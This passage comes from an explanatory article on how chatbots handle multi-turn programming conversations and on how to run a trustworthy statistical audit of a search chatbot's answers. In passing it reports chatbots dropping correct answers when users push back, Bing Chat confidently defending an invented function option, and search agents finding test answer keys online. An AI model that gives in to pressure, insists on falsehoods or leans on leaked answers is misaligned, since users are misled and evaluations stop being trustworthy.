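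The search column is the closest to a search-engine chatbot, and added details lowered scores the most in that column. That result needs to be replicated, because the agent did better when the conversation also included changed details and new tasks, and GPT-5.1 lost only 4 points from added details.

Three models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero as coding agents in the combined condition. GPT-5.1 often used all 100 actions it was allowed per message, mostly to look through files. Its zero is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its code in an ordinary chat.

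Training can also reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 71.7% on conversations that revealed the task in pieces.

### When the user changes a requirement, or almost does

A user may also suggest a change and then decide against it. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four versions of a conversation for each of 414 tasks, 100 of them coding tasks. In the basic version, the user revealed the task over several messages. The other three inserted two user messages that either asked neutral questions about one requirement, proposed a change and then rejected it, or proposed the same change and then accepted it.

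Across eight models and four kinds of task, accuracy was 91.7% when the user gave the whole task in one message and 55.4% in the basic conversation. It was 51.0% with the neutral questions, 49.9% with the accepted change and 47.4% with the rejected one.

Several models did far better on code than these averages suggest:

| Model | One message | Basic conversation | Neutral questions | Rejected change | Accepted change |
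|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 92% | 85% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 90% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 68% | 94% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 58% | 81% | 88% |

Gradually revealing a coding task hurt these four models' results only a little, but some of the extra messages hurt them a lot. Oddly, two questions that didn't change the task lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score by 30 points.

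The only change to the code tasks was a new function name, such as `intersperse_revised` for `intersperse`. The graders failed any program that used the wrong name or defined both. A program that kept the old name as an alias, which some programmers would welcome, therefore failed even if it worked. The low scores may reflect naming errors more than errors in programming logic. They also don't show what happens when a user changes something harder, such as which duplicates to keep.

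Chen and colleagues also looked at new errors, which are tasks that a model got right in the basic conversation but wrong after a proposed change. Across ten models and all four kinds of task, when the user rejected the change, the rejected proposal appeared in 446 of 748 new errors (60%). When the user accepted the change, the requirement it replaced appeared in 201 of 649 (31%). In one case, the user proposed raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and got $8 instead of $6.

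The counts don't prove that the old material caused all those errors. The software searched the whole reply, including explanations and code comments, so it could count a reply that merely mentioned the rejected idea. Searching correct replies for the same material would show how often it appears harmlessly.

Chatbots can break a working program even when the user asks for a change that shouldn't affect what it does. In *CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked for a Python function and then for nine revisions, such as removing comments or avoiding recursion, that were not supposed to change what the function did. The share of GPT-5's programs that passed the tests fell by 20% on one benchmark and 27% on another between the first version and the last. Across all eight models, requests to change the underlying logic broke about 21% of the programs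 that had been working. The simulated user never reported a failed test, so the models were not prompted to fix the errors. A user who reruns the tests after each revision would catch many of these errors and could go back to the last working version.

### Do later messages fix earlier defects?

An error message gives the model information it lacked when it wrote the code, and error messages helped all four models in the library-version tests by Misra and colleagues. Results from real conversations are less consistent.

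For *Developer-LLM Conversations*, Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025) collected 587,568 conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to July 2025, all containing code. About 81% had only one question and one answer. To follow defects from turn to turn, they selected stretches of at least five turns on the same programming task and checked the code with analysis tools that don't run it.

Over successive turns, some problems became more common and others rarer. In Python, the share of code with an undefined variable rose from 23.5% in the first turn to 32.8% in the fifth, while import errors fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. In Java, missing comments fell from 78.1% to 63.4%. The most common problems in JavaScript, C++ and C# showed no significant trend.

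The Python figures are hard to interpret. If a chatbot replies with only the lines it has changed, those lines may use variables from its previous answer, and the tool would report them as undefined even though the user's full program works. The tool also reports an import error when it can't find a library on the computer doing the analysis, even if the code is correct. Long conversations are also a biased sample, since users whose problem disappeared after the second answer had no reason to continue. The study doesn't support the idea that more turns reliably clean up code, but it can't show how often a follow-up solves the user's problem.

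Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 cases in which a syntax error disappeared from one answer to the next. The user had pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix in 23.0% of them, asked a guiding question in 17.0% and given specific instructions in 16.4%. Because the sample includes only successes, we can't tell which approach works best.

The quality of the answer probably depends a great deal on what the user can report. In *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked on long projects with simulated users modeled on real conversation logs. The agents passed more than 75% of the tests for new features when the user was a software architect and fewer than 25% when the user was a non-coder. The simulated users could also give up early, which may account for part of the gap.

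### When the user doubts the answer

A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" can change a chatbot's answer even though it adds no facts about the code. An early study, *Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023), found that models often abandoned their original answers when a follow-up challenged them. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The model's accuracy fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1% as the user repeated "Think again" up to nine times. In a control where the user only repeated the question, accuracy moved by less than 3 points.

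More recent models don't all change their answers when challenged. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 2,500 mathematics problems that had a solution and 2,600 that didn't. They then challenged each answer in three ways: asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the specific answer was correct, and suggesting 36, which was almost always wrong.

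GPT-4o kept over 99% of its right answers to the solvable problems, but it also repeated more than 70% of its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers. When it had wrongly given a number for an unsolvable problem, it often corrected itself after a neutral challenge, but it did so only 13% of the time after the user suggested 36 as the answer. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected at least 62% of its wrong answers to solvable problems but gave up 31% to 43% of its right ones. The paper's appendix implies that it gave up even more right answers, so the exact share is uncertain.

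Standing firm is right when the answer is right, and giving way is right when it is wrong. Which policy does better overall depends on how often each happens. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability a. When challenged, it abandons a share l of its right answers and corrects a share g of its wrong ones. The challenge changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)g − al

which is positive only if a < g / (g + l). If the chatbot abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, the threshold is 67%. A challenge would raise its accuracy from 50% to 55% on hard questions but lower it from 90% to 83% on easy ones. He and colleagues use the same fraction, g / (g + l), to estimate where accuracy would settle if the user kept asking.

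When a user questions its answer, a good chatbot would look for a reason to change it rather than always giving in or always holding firm. If the user asks, "Are you sure this works for dictionaries?", it should withdraw the `dict.fromkeys` method. If the user asks, "Shouldn't I use a set?", it should explain that a set would lose the order. In 2023, Bing Chat insisted that it was "not wrong" about an invented option, which shows the danger of holding firm without checking. The user can often settle the matter by running a small test, which is better evidence than the chatbot's second answer.

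### When to start again

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when the current one goes badly, and to put everything they have said into one message. The best support for this is a comparison on four kinds of task, including code:

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All details in one message, in a new conversation | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| Details over several messages | 59.1% | 50.4% |
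| The same, with every message repeating all earlier details | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| The same, with one full summary at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

In both the top and bottom rows, the model gets every detail in one final message. The main difference is whether the old conversation comes before that message, and scores were 14 to 18 points higher without the conversation. Adding a full summary at the end had already raised scores by 16 to 18 points, so restating the requirements and removing the old conversation each helped by a similar amount. Tack and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.5 on database queries. When the user switched tasks, restating the current request exactly in each message raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% for a single complete question.

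The advantage of using one message may be small for newer models on short coding tasks. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each scored only 3 points higher with one message than in the basic conversation, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did equally well in both. Starting again makes most sense after a wrong first answer, several changes of plan or a switch to another task. If the code works and the user wants one small addition, continuing and rerunning the tests is probably easier.

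The new question should leave out ideas the user has rejected. Chen and colleagues found that including a proposal and its rejection lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%, even when the whole task was in one message. Users can ask the chatbot to write the summary, as Laban and colleagues suggest, but they should check it for abandoned requirements and the chatbot's own assumptions.

It should keep any evidence from the conversation, such as an error message. For the duplicates question, the user might write: "In Python, how do I remove duplicate dictionaries from a list and keep the order of first appearance? Two dictionaries are duplicates if they have the same keys and values. `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` fails with: unhashable type: 'dict'." This wording would also give a search-engine chatbot every condition before it searches, which might help, but these experiments didn't measure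 that.

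## How to run a measurement that can be trusted

Most of the code experiments described so far tested models without search, so someone who wants to know how well a particular search-engine chatbot answers programming questions may have to measure it themselves. The study outlined here would measure how often one chatbot correctly answers questions about Python, JavaScript and Go, and how often the result depends on the wording. It has 100 questions, four wordings of each and three runs of each wording, which makes 1,200 answers. The results are invented. The advice draws on audits of search chatbots and on statistical work on language models in general.

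### Choosing the questions and wordings

The researchers first decide which questions the result should apply to, then draw a random sample from a list of them, such as every question about the three languages posted on Stack Overflow in the past two months. If they picked by hand, they would probably choose memorable questions, including some they had already seen a chatbot get wrong.

A study of correctness should count a repeated question once, because repeats add little information. When Sielinski had ChatGPT write 200 queries about multivitamins, only 152 were distinct. Keeping the repeats made sense there because the aim was to imitate real searches.

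For each question, the researchers write a rubric and functional tests. They check that the tests accept a correct solution and reject a plausible wrong one, such as `list(set(xs))` for the duplicates question. They try the whole procedure on ten extra questions, fix any problems, and leave those ten out of the results.

They also write all four wordings before they see any answers. Someone who has watched the chatbot fail can easily, even without meaning to, write a wording that makes it fail again. For the duplicates question, the four might be:

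- "How do I remove duplicates from a Python list and keep the order?"
- "How can I drop repeated items from a Python list without rearranging it?"
- "python list remove duplicates preserve order"
- "My Python list has repeated values. I need each value once, in order of first appearance. What code should I use?"

Two programmers who haven't seen any answers confirm that the same solutions would be correct for all four wordings. The researchers then store the file somewhere that records the date, so others can check that it hasn't changed since. Wordings that add a condition or switch the programming language need their own tests and belong in a separate comparison.

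Google may not show an AI Overview when a question is reworded as keywords. In an audit by Xu and colleagues, overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but 9.5% of other searches. The topics also differed, so phrasing may not explain the whole gap. A study of AI Overviews should record "no overview" separately from a declined answer, because the user still gets the ordinary search results.

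### Collecting the answers

Each wording gets its own session, with a new browser profile, no cookies and memory switched off, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

The researchers collect the answers in three rounds on different days. Each round includes every wording of every question once, in random order. If they ran the first wording on Monday and the second on Friday, a chatbot update on Wednesday could look like an effect of the wording.

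Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used software to submit questions to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, with a limit of 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, 1,200 answers would take 24 hours. But a website's terms may forbid automated use or restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that six of nine AI companies had terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way. Researchers can also paste the questions by hand, which would take about 40 hours at two minutes each.

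Researchers need to script follow-ups in advance, for example by asking the question in its first wording and then sending "Are you sure?" They send the same second message whether the first answer was right or wrong, and grade both answers. Error messages are harder to script, because "It stops with: unhashable type: 'dict'" makes no sense if the chatbot suggested a loop that works. Researchers can instead follow a fixed rule, in which they run the code on a chosen input, paste the error if there is one, and otherwise end the conversation.

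For each answer, the researchers save:

- the date, time and location
- the product, the subscription plan, the model name on the screen and the settings
- the exact wording, the round and any earlier messages
- the full text, including parts behind a "Show more" button
- the links, with a copy of each linked page
- the search query, if the product displays it

They also decide in advance what to do when a page fails to load. Retrying a failed load is reasonable, but retrying after a bad answer would bias the results.

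### Grading without knowing the source

Before grading, someone removes the product's name and layout from the answers, gives each one a random number and shuffles them. The graders see a standard version of the question instead of the wording that produced the answer. A grader may still recognize a chatbot's style, but these steps make it harder to favor one wording or system.

The researchers run the code as written, in an isolated environment with fixed versions of the language and libraries. The isolation is needed partly because a suggested package could be malicious. If the researchers quietly repaired a missing import, the score would reflect their work as well as the chatbot's.

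Two graders mark each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. The researchers keep the original marks so that they can report how well the two graders agreed. At five minutes per answer, grading would take two graders about 200 hours. If there is less time, dropping a wording or a run is better than dropping questions.

### The summary figures

These invented results come from one run of each wording. The first three rows are for the first wording only.

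| Figure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each outcome | Answers with that outcome, divided by all answers | 70% correct, 12% partially correct, 14% wrong, 4% declined |
| Confident errors among all answers | Answers with an error and no warning about it, divided by all answers | 18% |
| Confident errors among answers with an error | The same answers, divided by all answers with an error | 82% |
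| Questions whose result changes | Questions answered correctly under some wordings but not others, divided by all questions | 30% |
| Worst result across wordings | Questions answered correctly under every wording, divided by all questions | 52% |

Of the 12 partially correct answers, eight contain something false and four only leave something out. Adding those eight to the 14 wrong answers gives 22 answers with an error, and 18 of those have no useful warning.

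Both rates of confident error are necessary. Suppose a second chatbot makes only five errors in 100 answers but never gives a warning. It misleads readers less often than the first (5% of answers compared with 18%), but 100% of its errors come without a warning.

The last two rows are sensitive to luck. Suppose a chatbot answers each question correctly in 90% of runs, whatever the wording. With one run of each of four wordings, correctness would appear to depend on the wording for about 34% of questions, and only 66% would be correct under all four. With three runs of each wording, counting a wording as correct if at least two runs are correct, these figures become 11% and 89%. Repeated runs therefore remove much of the false effect, but not all of it.

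Researchers can separate the effect of wording from chance by comparing two rates of disagreement. If two runs of the same wording disagree on 12% of questions and two runs of different wordings disagree on 20%, rewording accounts for only about 8 of those 20 percentage points.

### How precise is 70%?

The 100 questions are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a share p of n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

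margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 9 percentage points. Its accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be from 61% to 79%.

As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, researchers should average the answers to each question and calculate the uncertainty from those averages. The 12 answers to one question are not independent, because a chatbot that lacks information about a function is likely to fail every time. Putting all 1,200 answers into the formula would wrongly shrink the margin to 2.6 points.

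Suppose the chatbot gets 60 questions right in all 12 answers, 20 questions right in six and 20 questions right in none. Its accuracy is again 70%. The standard deviation of the 100 question scores is 0.40. Dividing it by √100 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.9 points, so the 1,100 extra answers have reduced the margin by only about one point. Questions about the same library function may also need grouping. When Miller grouped the related questions in a reading test, the uncertainty was three times as large as the simple formula had given.

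Extra runs help more when many questions get mixed results from run to run. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Three runs then reduce the margin of error by about 25% compared with one, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 42%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

### Comparing two wordings

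Suppose one run of the second wording gives 62 correct answers, eight fewer than the first. The totals hide how many individual questions changed:

| | Second wording correct | Second wording not correct |
|---|---|---|
| First wording correct | 56 | 14 |
| First wording not correct | 6 | 24 |

The scores differ by only 8 points, but the result changed for 20 questions. Of these, 14 favored the first wording and 6 favored the second. An exact McNemar test uses only those 20. If the wordings were equally good, each of the 20 would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would be about 0.12. This is weak evidence that the first wording is better.

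It is also weak evidence that the wordings are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the first wording could be much better. Pairing the results by question reduced the margin of error to 9 points. It would have been about 13 if each wording had been tested on different questions.

The same 8-point difference would be convincing if eight answers had changed from right to wrong under the second wording and none from wrong to right, because the p-value would then be about 0.008. Readers therefore need the number of answers that changed in each direction, as well as the scores of 70% and 62%.

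Four wordings make six pairs, and testing them all makes a false alarm more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The simplest remedy is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six and count only p-values below about 0.0083. The researchers could also choose one main comparison before they start.

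To use all three runs, they calculate the share of correct runs for each question under each wording, subtract one share from the other and average the 100 differences. Extra runs may reduce the uncertainty of this average more than they would for a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more uncertainty to the difference than the choice of questions does. For a set of 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them, the smallest reliable difference was 11 points with unpaired single runs and 2 to 4 points with paired questions and averaged runs. The same may be true of two wordings given to one chatbot, but Wang didn't test that.

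A pilot study can show how many questions the comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, Miller's formula comes to

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the differences between the two wordings on each question. In the invented data, V is about 0.19. Detecting a difference of 8 points would take about 240 questions with one run of each wording, and detecting 3 points would take about 1,700. With 100 questions, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

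In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, but the calculation uses a variance of 1/9 where the example's assumptions imply 1/12. The corrected number is about 730, and even that assumes no randomness in the answers.

### Why one run of an audit can mislead

Sielinski's March 2026 study of citations provides the most direct evidence on this problem in search chatbots. Two answers to the same query cited exactly the same set of sites in only 3% to 8% of pairs for SearchGPT and Perplexity, and in at most 0.1% for Gemini.

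Sielinski used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in each site's share of citations. From a batch of about 200 answers, a computer draws a new batch of the same size at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the uncertainty interval. In one batch of SearchGPT answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of citations (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%).

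Tom's Guide's lead was probably real, even if one batch was weak evidence for it, because the site was also the most cited in the series of 25 batches collected over four hours. Sielinski concludes from the overlap that the batch can't show which site SearchGPT cites more, but checking whether two intervals overlap doesn't test the difference between the sites.

Gemini's answers about bird feeders are a stronger example. National Geographic received 3.2% of citations on the first day and almost none on the next eight. The bootstrap interval from the first day, 2.4% to 4.2%, was far above the nine-day average of 0.5%. The bootstrap only resampled the answers collected that day, so it couldn't show that the day was unusual.

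An audit that submits 1,000 programming questions once can therefore estimate that day's accuracy quite precisely but still be a poor guide to accuracy the following week. Sielinski's citation figures don't give error margins for programming answers, because citations may vary more than correctness does. Collecting the three runs on different days would show how much correctness varies from day to day.

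The bootstrap also works for the programming study if it draws whole questions, each with all 12 answers. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, supports this grouped sampling. Researchers should set the number of questions in advance, because stopping when the interval looks narrow can overstate the precision. In Sielinski's data, the intervals for SearchGPT sometimes narrowed and then widened again as the sample grew.

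### When the product changes

A company can change the model, its hidden instructions or the search system without telling users. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of seven companies with both a chatbot and an API (an interface through which other software can use a model) disclosed which dated version of a model was behind the chatbot. Even through an API, a name may not identify one model. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten releases in 19 months.

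Such changes can matter. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional ideas. When they repeated the test through the same API name two months later, the balance of harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. Answers to programming questions may be less affected, but a two-month study could still average results from two different products.

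Repeating 20 control questions every day would help detect a large change. The researchers also need to know how much the answers vary without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, in which the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. A few changed answers therefore don't prove there was an update. The final report should give the test dates as part of the result.

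### Personal settings and location

Switching off memory makes a study easier to repeat but less like ordinary use. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), regular users pasted set questions into new chats in their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. The same prompts could get different answers in those accounts than from a model with no information about the user. Results from accounts with no saved information therefore apply best to new users. A small extra test could check whether answers about Go get worse when an account has a saved note such as "I work in Python".

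Location can affect both the search results and whether an AI Overview appears. Xu and colleagues ran all their searches from Northern Virginia and limit their conclusions to the United States. Location probably matters less for programming questions in English than for restaurant searches, but repeating 20 questions from another country would be a quick way to check.

### The website and the API

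Researchers often test models through an API because it is faster and gives them more control. Wang, Baumann and colleagues asked seven systems the same questions through both the API and the website, five times each, between March and May 2026. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated answers also agreed slightly more often through the API (96.9% versus 94.8%).

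The choice between the API and the website could reverse a ranking. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Adding publicly circulated versions of the websites' hidden instructions to the API requests did not close the accuracy gap.

The API and the website may have used slightly different versions of a model, which would explain some of the gap between them. None of the tests was about programming, and the researchers switched off web search or, for Gemini, told the model not to use it. With search on, the gap could be larger, because the API and the website may search in different ways. Researchers who want to describe what users of a website see should test the website.

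### When the answer key is online

A chatbot with search may find the test itself online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using medical questions and agents that search the web at length. They distinguish between pages about the test, pages with the question or its source text, and pages with both the question and its answer. Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older set. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

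To cover both old and new programming questions, a study can use 50 published questions and 50 new ones, and report the results for each set separately. The researchers can also flag answers that link to the page the question came from. They should keep the new questions and their tests offline until they have collected every answer.

### What one striking example can show

In 2023, Bing Chat insisted that a function had an option it didn't have. One such case proves that the chatbot can make this error and can suggest a cause to test. It can't show how common the error is, partly because people are more likely to share a spectacular failure than a correct answer. If 1,000 people each ask one question and the chatbot makes a serious error 1% of the time, about ten of them will get a serious error they could post.

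A single success can be strong evidence when luck is very unlikely to explain it. Wang gives the example of a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. A correct answer to the duplicates question is much weaker evidence, because `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` appears on many web pages.

Someone who finds a striking error should save the question's wording, the date, and the answer's full text and links, then submit the same question ten more times in fresh sessions. If the error returns eight times, it is clearly a recurring problem with that question. If it never returns, it may be rare, or the product may have changed. Even 100 correct answers in a row would not rule the error out, because a chatbot that makes it 3% of the time would still avoid it in all 100 runs about one time in 20.
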